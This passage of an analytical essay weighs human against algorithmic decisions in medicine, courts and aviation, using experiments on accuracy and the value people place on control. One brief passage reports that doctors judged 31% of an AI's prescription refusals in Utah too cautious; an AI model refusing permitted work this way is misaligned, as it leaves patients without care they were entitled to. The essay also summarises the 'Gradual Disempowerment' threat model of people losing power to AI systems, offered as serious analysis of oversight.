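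Objections based on autonomy would remain even if the predictor were accurate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* holds that predictions from traits such as race, age or income threaten a patient's autonomy, since the patient's own values should guide the decision. Training a model on the patient's own words partly answers this. Starke and Jox also object that a model can't understand the personal reasoning behind a preference, which they think respecting the patient requires. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what understanding means. The dispute is about whether respecting patients means giving them the treatment they would have chosen or having someone engage with their reasons, and accuracy scores measure only how well a model predicts the treatment.

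Not all surrogates accept the aim of substituted judgment. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have wanted. A common theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Some also feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny expensive care.

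Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about which decision is made for them or about who makes it. They suggest, among other things, letting people state while they still can whether they would want a chosen relative or the predictor to decide. Earp and colleagues cite other writers who suggest having the predictor draft a person's written instructions for that person to correct. Both proposals leave the authority with the patient, and the second also produces a record of how often the predictor was wrong.

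### Language models as judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a decision whose aim is in dispute, using the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had shown the same pattern, and the judges had shown the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

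In their follow-up, participants decided which state's law applied to the car accident, which involved people connected to two states. Some had to apply a firm rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply a looser standard, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes.

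A "mistake" in this experiment meant a departure from the law. That is a fair way to score judges under the firm rule. The looser standard gives judges discretion, so an answer that differs from the expected one may still be lawful, and a perfect score shows less. Some departures, however, look more like habit than discretion. In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), Spamann and Klerman report that judges who were supposed to apply the looser standard tended to decide by the older rule.

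Posner doubts that strict obedience to rules makes a better judge. In an April 2026 lecture, he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Judges sometimes bend a rule because applying it would be absurd or cruel. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes a passage from *Judge AI* that treats this ability as a strength.

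The experiments don't show that judges make good use of their ability to depart from a rule. In the war crimes case, they responded to how appealing the defendant was, which is closer to favoritism than to protecting someone from a bad rule. To find out whether judges depart from rules wisely, researchers would have to vary how unjust the rule's result was and see whether judges departed from the rule more often when the result was more unjust.

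*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) comes closer to testing decisions about values. It compared three language models with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions in which following the rule conflicted with justice in the particular case. People balanced the two. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they ignored the law. The models were also far more consistent than people.

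A model that answers the same question consistently may still answer differently when the question is reworded. Purushothama (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that changing only the format of a question about legal meaning could lead models to very different conclusions. Irrelevant details can therefore affect a model as well as a judge, though perhaps not the same details. Telling models how to weigh principles doesn't reliably work either. Christoph Engel and colleagues gave models moral dilemmas with explicit guidance on which principles to apply. Some models didn't follow the guidance, and one followed a single principle but didn't balance two, according to the abstract that Roth (2026) reprints in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest Claude model in these experiments, came closest to the human answers, so later models may balance principles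 better.

Posner prefers human judges in close cases, though he doesn't claim they would be more accurate. He said in the lecture that he would rather have a person flip the coin "so we can argue about it." If two outcomes are equally lawful, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either a judge or a model, so the choice between them depends on the value of having a person decide.

### How far the record reaches

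Premise 5 is true of some parts of a reserved decision and false of others.

| Part of the decision | Does the record apply? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting what each option would lead to | Yes, if researchers can check the outcome and the tool estimates the effect of each option |
| Applying a clear rule to agreed facts | Partly; language models did this more consistently than judges in a few experiments |
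| Predicting what a patient would want | Partly; simple rules and an early prototype roughly match relatives in imagined situations |
| Weighing aims that the law leaves open | Only as evidence that people do it inconsistently |
| Deciding who may set the aims | No |

The third row also applies to any question that the law defines by what people think. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would do, and researchers can compare an answer with survey results. *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (Duke Today, 2026) reports that Duke University researchers did this with chatbots, which performed well in some areas and showed worrying patterns in others.

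The judge's role in weighing values doesn't justify a law that also reserves the forecasts in a sentencing or custody decision to the judge. Studies of forecasts don't justify giving the weighing of values to an algorithm, either. To justify that, researchers would need to know how much of the variation in how people weigh values is noise and how much is judgment.

An experiment could test whether judges' inconsistencies are mistakes or reflect value judgments that a formula would miss. Judges would sentence a set of offenders from written files, forecasting the outcome of each possible sentence and stating how much weight they give each aim of sentencing. Months later they would sentence the same offenders again, with irrelevant details changed. The researchers would then show each judge the cases where the two sentences differed, or where a sentence didn't fit the judge's stated weights,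 and ask which sentence the judge stood by and why. Other judges would assess whether those reasons could apply to similar cases. If judges called most of the differences mistakes, little would be lost by using a formula with fixed weights. If they defended the differences with reasons that other judges accepted, the formula would lose something that no study of accuracy has measured.

For patients, the experiment would start with people likely to lose the ability to decide, such as those in the early stages of dementia. They would record their wishes, and researchers would compare how accurately relatives alone, software alone, and relatives who had seen the software's prediction could predict them. Researchers would score the predictions separately for people whose wishes are unusual. Participants could also say whether they would rather have a relative choose wrongly or software choose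 correctly.

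## Whose agency a reserved decision protects and what it is worth

Judging premise 6, that the agency a rule preserves is not worth the loss, requires asking whose agency it is. A patient who would rather have a relative choose wrongly than have software choose correctly is exercising agency at their own risk. A radiologist who overrules better software is also exercising agency, but the risk falls on the patient.

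### Three holders of agency

A rule can protect the agency of the official who decides, of the person the decision is about, or of the public, which governs itself through elections and laws. A rule that protects one of them often doesn't protect the others.

| Rule | Who holds the power to decide | Who bears most of the cost of a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist must sign every report | The radiologist | Patients |
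| A judge may overrule a bail score | The judge | Defendants jailed needlessly and victims of crime |
| A patient may refuse treatment | The patient | The patient |
| A legislature must set the aims of sentencing | The public, through its representatives | Offenders, victims and taxpayers |

A radiologist's final say gives patients no more control over their treatment. Many never meet the person who reads their scan, and software could send its report to the same treating doctor. A judge's final say can help defendants if they have a chance to persuade the judge, but bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided before the hearing, so defendants there had little more influence over the judge than over the risk score. A right to request human review of an automated decision does more for the affected person, who at least controls whether to use it.

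The case is different when patients choose for themselves. A competent adult can generally refuse a life-saving operation, even if every doctor and every algorithm recommends it. Better forecasts give the patient better information but don't transfer the decision to whoever made the forecast. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* applies the same distinction to patients who can no longer speak, arguing that even highly accurate predictions of their wishes "reconstruct probabilities, not authorship." A radiologist can't claim authorship in this sense, because the life at stake is the patient's.

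### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have measured how much money people will give up to keep control of a decision. This is hard because people usually keep control to get better results, so an experiment has to separate that instrumental value from the intrinsic value of control.

Bartling and colleagues separated them in two stages. In the first, a participant could keep the right to run a risky project or hand it to someone else. Whoever held the right chose the project and an effort level, and more effort raised the chance of success but cost more. The participant also named the lowest effort by the other person at which they would hand over the right. At that level, keeping the right and giving it up should be equally attractive. In the second stage, the participant put a cash value on two gambles. The gambles had the same payoffs as keeping the right and giving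 it up, which the participant did not know, but involved no decision right.

Suppose that keeping the right to decide gives someone a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64. They will hand it over only if the other person's effort gives them at least a 55% chance of 190 points and a 45% chance of 100. When they later evaluate these as plain gambles, they value the first at 120 points and the second at 140. They therefore require a gamble worth 20 points more to them before they give up control, a premium of 16.7% over the value of the first gamble.

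The average premium in the original experiment, with Swiss participants, was also 16.7%. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated it in Cologne and found 17.0%. They also tested pairs who had to agree on each choice. The premium was 8.6% for pairs who worked together smoothly and 38.7% for pairs in which someone felt excluded or gave up. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only nine pairs.

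Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler design. Participants estimated their own chance of answering a quiz question correctly and a partner's chance of answering a different one, then chose which to bet on. The estimates let the researchers distinguish a desire for control from overconfidence. Given those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but the participants did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control. This premium varied widely among participants. An earlier version of the paper reported that the most common premium was zero and that some participants preferred to give up control.

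A newer experiment confirms that some people don't want to choose. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, first found two lotteries that a participant considered equally good, then asked what the participant would pay to pick one instead of having another person pick. Because the participant valued both lotteries equally, choosing could not improve the result. The 1,422 participants paid an average of 5.0% of what the lotteries were worth. About 54% would pay something to choose, 19% would pay nothing, and 27% would pay to have someone else choose. When the alternative was a coin toss instead of a person, the average payment fell by half.

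Having to think about the options also makes people more willing to delegate the decision. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2026) found this in a large investment experiment, even among experienced decision-makers. People may therefore value the right to decide more in the abstract than when they have to weigh the options themselves.

Researchers disagree about why people pay to keep control of a decision. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the Swiss experiment in France and Japan and found premiums of 13% to 25%. In some sessions a computer program replaced the other person, so keeping control could not give participants power over someone or freedom from someone's interference. The premium persisted, and Ferreira and colleagues attribute it to self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. Neri and Rommeswinkel,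 in *Decision Rights*, found that most participants in their experiment valued decision rights because they disliked others interfering in their outcomes. Pikulina and Tergiman, in *Preferences for Power*, found that a substantial fraction of people would accept lower pay for power over others that brought them no other benefit.

The motive for wanting control matters for the law. Someone who dislikes interference has a reason to want control of their own medical treatment, but giving a judge the final say doesn't help a defendant with that preference, because someone else still decides. The case for a rule is even worse if officials want the final say because they enjoy power over others, since a legislature has no obvious reason to indulge them.

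### Who pays for the official's agency

Participants paid the premiums in these experiments out of their own earnings, so it is reasonable to respect their choice. Owens and colleagues point out that losing money through overconfidence plainly makes people worse off, but giving up money for control may not, since they get something they wanted.

A radiologist who overrules better software gets the control while the patient bears the risk. Suppose the radiologist would give up $2 of a $10 fee to make the decision personally, and that doing so exposes the patient to an expected harm of $50. The $2 is good evidence of what the decision is worth to the radiologist, but it doesn't show that the patient should bear a $50 loss. Even if the radiologist would pay $60, the patient would still be worse off without compensation. A patient could also agree to the arrangement, but a rule that covers every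 scan applies whether or not the patient agrees.

The desire to decide may cause some of the loss from overrides. Buffat and colleagues warn that an organization cares mainly about results, so members who value holding decision rights may delegate too little. If doctors share this preference, some will overrule software more often than the evidence warrants, and their patients will be worse off.

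None of the experiments involved anyone's health or freedom, and many of the participants were students playing for small sums. Paying a 17% premium to control a gamble worth a few dollars doesn't imply that anyone would accept a 17% greater chance of a missed cancer. The experiments show that many people value deciding for its own sake, but a legislature can't use them to calculate how many lives that value is worth.

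### Arguments that don't depend on results

Philosophers and lawyers who defend human decisions offer four main arguments that, if sound, hold even when people decide less accurately than algorithms. They seldom appeal to what officials would pay.

The argument from dignity has three premises:

1. Whoever makes a serious decision about a person owes that person recognition as a person.
2. Only someone who can understand what the decision means to that person can give this recognition.
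3. Software can't understand this.

One argument for having a person make serious decisions about people is that those affected are owed recognition, which only another person can give. The claim that recognition is owed is plausible for a prison sentence, which expresses a judgment of the offender, but much less so for reading a chest X-ray, which is a judgment about a lung. The argument also requires the person deciding to consider the case. A doctor who rejects an insurance claim in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's reportedly did, gives the patient no more recognition than a program would. And because the recognition is owed to the patient, the patient should be able to give it up for a better diagnosis, so a rule that forbids this is hard to defend as respect for the patient.

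Answerability is the duty to give reasons for a decision and to accept criticism and consequences. The argument is that anyone who imposes a serious burden on someone must be answerable for it. Since only people can be answerable, a person must make the decision. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people can answer for decisions they didn't make case by case. A hospital director, for example, can answer for choosing software, testing it and failing to fix it. Australia's Robodebt scheme needed this kind of answerability most, because the fault was in the method and not in any one file.

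Someone who signs a decision without judging it has no reasons of their own to give, so they can answer only for having signed. Even careful judgment doesn't guarantee honest reasons. In the war crimes experiment, the federal judges' written reasons did not mention what had swayed them.

The third argument, about achievement, holds that doing difficult and worthwhile work through one's own skill is good for the person who does it, that expert judgment is such work, and that software removes this good when it takes over the judgment. *Autonomy by Design* describes how professionals could lose the ability to make informed judgments in their field and the capacity to form their own values about it. These losses are real, but they fall on the official making the decision. Chess players still achieve something at a game that computers play better, and their mistakes harm no one else. A radiologist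 could likewise practice on old scans without having the final say over a patient's diagnosis. The argument also doesn't support a rule that leaves professionals signing whatever software proposes, because signing takes no skill.

According to the argument from self-rule, governing one's own life is valuable even when one does it badly, and letting an algorithm decide against one's will destroys this value. Of the four arguments, this one comes closest to still applying when the person signs without judging. A patient who accepts the software's advice without reading it has still decided how much effort to spend on their own treatment, and can change their mind. The argument does not extend to an official who signs without reading, because the official is neglecting someone else's affairs.

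Self-rule can also belong to a whole public. Citizens might say they govern themselves only if public decisions are made by people they can question and remove. This is a better argument for reserving decisions for human judges than for radiologists, who don't exercise authority on the public's behalf in the same way. But a legislature that publishes a scoring formula and can amend it is also governing, and an elected judge whose decisions depend on what happened in last week's cases carries out the public's will poorly.

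### The public's agency and its gradual loss

The philosopher John Danaher developed the public version of this argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for government by algorithm. He argued, roughly, that public decisions are legitimate only if they are good and citizens can take part in them and understand how they are made. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results improve. Danaher modeled the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone authority over them. Danaher considered both resisting and accommodating algorithmic systems, and doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

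The argument applies better to some algorithms than to others. Anyone can check a points-based bail score, unlike a judge's private reasons for rejecting it. A neural network that recommends criminal sentences would be a much clearer threat. Giving an official the final say removes that threat only if the official understands the network's output well enough to explain it to the public.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry more about the public's power than its understanding. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people steer them directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and administrators has to keep their cooperation, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think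 this dependence may matter more than direct steering, and that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

AI would weaken both kinds of influence by replacing human work, even if no one intended it. Each institution has a reason to hand work over, because a company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps its human officials may fall behind a rival. But a government that lives mainly on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, much as some governments that live on oil revenue listen less today. Companies could also use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, so a loss of influence in one area would spread to others. In the worst case, Kulveit and colleagues write, people would permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and might not survive. This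 could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

A small model shows why the studies in the earlier sections could not detect such a harm. Suppose that 1,000 public offices can each save $1 million by letting software decide, and that each handover weakens the public's influence by an amount worth $3 million, with that loss spread evenly across the people served by all the offices. An office that counts only the effects on its own public sees a gain of $1 million and a loss of $3,000. If all the offices hand over their decisions, the total gain is $1 billion and the total loss is $3 billion.

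A study of one office would count its errors and costs, but not any loss of people's influence over the government. A randomized trial would miss that loss too, because people in both groups live under the same government and would be affected equally. The harm may also not begin until most offices have switched to algorithms. A country with one automated police force still depends on thousands of human officers elsewhere, so even a perfect study of the first handover might correctly find no harm.

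The remaining claim is hard to test, and Kulveit and colleagues support it mostly with economic reasoning and historical comparisons. They propose tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy, its share of major corporate decisions, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. But people who notice the loss might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist would lose out to competitors who don't, and that the institutions people would use to resist would be weakening at the same time.

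Even someone who accepts all of this may doubt that a final say in individual cases would help. In the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians still nominally make decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Oversight boards still meet but can't control the systems that carry out policy. A radiologist who signs whatever the software proposes is in a similar position, on a smaller scale. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, among other remedies, but they expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that keep it may lose ground to those that don't.

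Their argument therefore supports some reserved decisions much more than others. If soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, a government needs the consent of many people to use force against the public. Their power to refuse is a check on the government even if they rarely use it and are less accurate than software at identifying threats. Radiologists don't provide a check like this. Requiring their signatures keeps hospitals dependent on one profession, but only as long as the legislature keeps the requirement.

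### A price, a threshold or a right

There are at least three ways to weigh agency against lives, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same rule. Suppose a program screens 100,000 women for breast cancer each year. When radiologists make the final decision, they recall as many healthy women as the software alone would, but they miss more cancers. Two more women die as a result, which is an added risk of death of 1 in 50,000 for each woman screened.

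The first approach puts a dollar value on agency. At $10 million a life, the two deaths cost $20 million, or $200 per woman screened. If radiologists earn $10 a reading and value making the decision at 17% of that, their agency is worth $1.70 per reading, or $170,000 a year, which is less than 1% of the loss. The rule would be justified on this approach only if the women and the wider public valued a human decision enough to make up the rest, and women who prefer software would reduce that value.

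Under a threshold, protecting agency takes priority until the harm reaches a set limit. With a limit of one additional death per 100,000 women, the software should decide here. If radiologists caused only 0.9 additional deaths, they would keep the final say, although reserving the decision for them would still cost $9 million a year. A threshold suits people who find it offensive to put a value on agency but don't think it is worth any number of lives. Its weakness is that twenty rules reserving decisions for humans could each cause 0.9 additional deaths per 100,000 people and stay within the limit, while together they would cause 18.

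A right holds whatever this kind of calculation shows, so it matters who has it. Radiologists with a right to the final say would keep it whether that led to 2 additional deaths a year or 200, which few people would accept. If each woman instead has a right to a human reader, she can weigh the 1-in-50,000 risk for herself. If 10% of the women insist on a radiologist, the expected number of additional deaths falls from 2 to 0.2 a year, and the women who made that choice bear the risk.

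| Way of weighing | Should radiologists keep the final say? |
|---|---|
| Price | Only if a human decision is worth $200 per woman to everyone combined |
| Threshold of one additional death per 100,000 | No |
| Radiologists' right | Yes, whatever the cost in lives |
| Patients' right | Only for women who ask for it |

The public's agency is the hardest to fit into this table, because nobody knows how much one rule contributes to it. Suppose society would pay $20 trillion to avoid the permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Spending $20 million a year on the screening rule would then be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of that outcome by one in a million. No study could confirm or rule out an effect so small. The rule might even raise that chance, since a signature that changes nothing can reassure the public that people are still in control, which is Green's complaint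 about human oversight. Anyone who defends the radiologist's signature on these grounds has to explain how it gives the public any power, and why the same $20 million wouldn't buy more power elsewhere.

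## Rules that keep human authority at a lower cost

A legislature that wants to keep some human authority can choose among five designs that fall between full automation and giving humans the final say in every case. Each design involves a tradeoff.

| Design | Who decides | Accuracy given up | Agency kept | Left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case allocation by confidence | The algorithm where it is confident, a person elsewhere | Little or none, if tested locally | Officials', in hard cases | People harmed by confident mistakes |
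| Final say for people with a proven record | The algorithm, unless a qualified person overrides it | Little, if the records are long enough | A few officials' | Cases that no qualified person sees |
| Overrides with a recorded reason | The algorithm, unless an official records a good reason | Depends on which overrides the requirement deters | Officials', within limits | Cases where an official has a sound hunch but no provable fact |
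| Human decision on request | The algorithm, unless the affected person asks for a human | The human's shortfall, where people ask | The affected person's | People who don't know they can ask |
| Human control of aims and thresholds, with sampled audits | A public body sets the rules and the algorithm applies them | The errors a person would have caught case by case | The public's | People with unusual cases |

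### Giving people the uncertain cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested case allocation on fact-checking. American adults, who were paid for accuracy and could look things up, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

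Calibration makes the best allocation easy to work out. If the AI's estimate is *x*, its accuracy is *x* when it answers "true" and 1 − *x* when it answers "false". Let *V*(*x*) be how often people are right after seeing that estimate. The AI should decide alone whenever

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

The researchers measured *V*(*x*) with 1,501 participants. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, better than a coin toss. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than the AI. The researchers then tested several arrangements on 2,000 new participants.

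| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where confident, otherwise people who don't see its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI where confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement scored 1.0 point lower than the AI alone and 2.6 points lower than the best allocation. Allocation also cut the time people spent by more than half. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made almost no difference, so an institution could let officials judge those cases without seeing the estimates.

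Agarwal and colleagues also used their measurements to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. Under allocation, people would decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and accuracy would be only 0.4 points higher than with the AI alone. Giving people the final say on every statement would be 3.7 points less accurate than allocation, compared with 1.6 points in the same calculation for GPT-4o. They assumed that people respond to an estimate in the same way whichever model produced it. If the prediction is right, better AI nearly eliminates the accuracy gained by involving people, but an institution could still leave them about one case in seven without losing accuracy.

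That may not hold for other tasks. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning a person's and an AI's probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than either would alone, unless the rule in effect always follows the same one of them. The fact-checking rule avoided this because the researchers had first measured how well people did at each level of the AI's confidence. A hospital would need similar measurements from its own staff and patients.

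Even under a well-tested allocation, nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. If the AI gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, and that confidence is accurate, about 50 of them will be wrong.

### Changing the advice or limiting the adjustment

If the law requires a human to make the final decision in every case, better advice can still improve those decisions. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either fact alone would have been right 76% of the time.

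Participants without advice were right 69.5% of the time. Those given the algorithm's best prediction for each personality type were right 76.2% of the time, about the same as the algorithm alone. Another group received advice based only on the sales and communications applicants, since people could judge the engineers without help. For one personality type, this changed the recommendation from "hire" to "don't hire". That was bad advice about engineers, but participants usually overruled it when the applicant was an engineer. This group overrode its advice more often than the group given the algorithm's best predictions (26% compared with 20%), but it was right 81.6% of the time.

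The researchers knew exactly what participants knew, but a hospital or court rarely knows this about its own decision-makers. This kind of advice can also mislead someone who doesn't understand its purpose, because a manager who always followed it would reject good engineers. Of the 961 participants who received some form of advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the results for those 376 were mostly inconclusive.

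Another compromise lets people adjust an algorithm's answer slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect model's. Many more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. Allowing larger adjustments hardly affected their choice.

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a less encouraging result with the same model. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's performance on a math test, using estimates from either the model or an equally accurate human. When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points but made the final predictions less accurate. Students adjusted estimates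 with large errors less often than those with small ones, and tended to adjust them by smaller amounts.

The two experiments' results are compatible because their participants had different alternatives to the algorithm. Without the model, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants would have relied on their own, worse forecasts, so persuading them to use it improved accuracy. Sele and Chugunova's students would have used human estimates as good as the algorithm's, so persuading them to use the algorithm brought no gain in accuracy to offset their bad adjustments.

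Suppose a model is off by 15 points on average and staff by 20. If half the staff use the model unchanged, the average error is 17.5. If letting staff adjust the model's forecasts raises use to 70% but increases the error of those forecasts to 16, the average falls to 17.2. If the institution can require everyone to use the unadjusted model, the average is 15. A tight limit on adjustments also prevents staff from correcting very large errors. If they may change a forecast by only 2 points, they can reduce a 40-point error only to 38.

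### Limiting who may override and why

A court could let only judges like the best 10% in the mid-Atlantic city override the algorithm, but it would first have to identify them. A judge whose overrides are right 60% of the time needs roughly 100 checked overrides before the record clearly differs from luck. Even then, if 100 judges with no skill each made 100 overrides, about three would be right at least 60 times.

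Officials could safely build a record by writing down what they would have decided while the algorithm's decision takes effect. In bail cases, this would show how defendants behave when the algorithm releases them and the judge would not have, but not how defendants would have behaved if the judge had released them against the algorithm's advice. The record also becomes less useful when the algorithm changes, since a judge who could correct the old version's mistakes may not be able to correct the new one's.

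A rule could instead let every official override the algorithm, but only after recording a fact that the algorithm lacked. This resembles the only form of collaboration that the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out, in which one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors. Confidence alone does not make an error obvious in this sense, so an official could override the algorithm because of a hip cast but not because of an impression of remorse.

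The effect depends on which overrides the requirement deters. The clinician in the earlier example overrode the formula 20 times and was right in 9 of those cases, so he or she made two fewer correct predictions than the formula. If the requirement stopped 9 of the 11 mistaken overrides and 4 of the 9 correct ones, the clinician would finish three ahead. If it mostly stopped correct overrides, the clinician would fall further behind. Allegheny County's hotline workers rejected many corrupted scores even when doing so required a supervisor's approval, which suggests that obstacles don't stop all useful overrides.

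People may also record a respectable reason that had little to do with their decision, as the federal judges in the war crimes experiment seem to have done. Requiring them to cite a fact that someone else can check reduces this problem. The institution can also learn from the cited facts which ones to add to the algorithm.

### Requests, thresholds and audits

A right to request a human decision gives control to the person affected. Suppose an algorithm refuses 200 benefit claims, 20 of them wrongly. Fifty people ask for a human decision, including 10 of those wrongly refused. If reviewers approve 80% of the valid claims and 20% of the invalid ones, they correct eight errors and make eight new ones. Overall accuracy stays the same. Fifty people get a human decision, but ten others with valid claims remain refused because they didn't ask for one.

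This design works best when the person who asks for a human decision also bears the risk. A defendant with a high risk score could ask for a judge, hoping for leniency, but future victims would have no say.

The public can keep control without anyone reviewing each case. A legislature could decide how much worse it is to release someone who commits a crime than to jail someone harmless, and set the cutoff for a bail score accordingly. The algorithm would then apply that cutoff to everyone, and auditors would check a random sample of decisions.

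Audits find common faults more reliably than rare ones. If a fault affects 5% of decisions, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one faulty decision. If it affects one decision in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%. Auditors also need evidence from outside the system, such as the payslips that would have exposed Michigan's averaging. Audits don't help a person whose case involves an unusual fact the algorithm doesn't consider if that case never enters the sample.

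### Collision warnings and eye screening

Aviation already has a rule that puts a machine's command above a person's. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which can tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. On July 1, 2002, near Überlingen in Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian passenger jet to descend while TCAS told them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a cargo plane followed TCAS and also descended, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators' 2004 report called the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory.

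In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, tightened those rules to require pilots to follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots keep a narrow veto, while controllers lose their authority for a few seconds. The case for obedience is unusually strong because TCAS coordinates the commands it gives the two aircraft, so if one crew overrides its command, the other crew's correct response can become fatal. The rule gives no protection against aircraft without a working transponder, which TCAS cannot detect.

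The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed a narrower kind of autonomous decision in medicine since 2018, when it authorized IDx-DR. This software checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and either refers the patient to an eye doctor or advises another screening in a year. No doctor has to interpret the photographs. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients in primary care. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

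Without an AI eye exam, many patients with diabetes get no eye exam at all. In a trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered an AI exam at the clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an exam within six months. If only 22% of patients see an eye doctor, even a doctor who never misses the disease would find only about 22% of cases, assuming the patients who go are as likely to have it as those who don't. But the software looks for only one disease, so a patient it clears may still have another that an eye doctor would have noticed, such as glaucoma. And if the software misses diabetic damage, the patient may wait a year for another check.

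### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a combination of case allocation and audits. An AI from the company Doctronic asks patients about their symptoms and other medicines, then decides whether to renew an existing prescription. It covers about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances. State and federal law do not ordinarily let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

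Medical Economics reports that the AI passes uncertain cases to a doctor, and that doctors must review its first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drugs before it may act alone in that class. This is a modest test of safety, because even if doctors found no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. In the second phase, the company would check 10% of cases.

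Seven months after the pilot launched, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the pilot had not yet shown how the AI performs alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. After a second doctor reviewed the first one's objections, at least one doctor had accepted 97%. At these rates, the AI would approve 720 of every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor would accept. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's clinical refusals too cautious.

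The 97% is generous, because the second doctor reviewed only the objections, so a second opinion could only raise the AI's score. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. Still, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, says the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

Agreement rates don't measure what happens to patients. The American College of Physicians objects that a refill request can reveal a worsening condition, and that agreement rates alone don't prove the AI is safe for independent use. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits.

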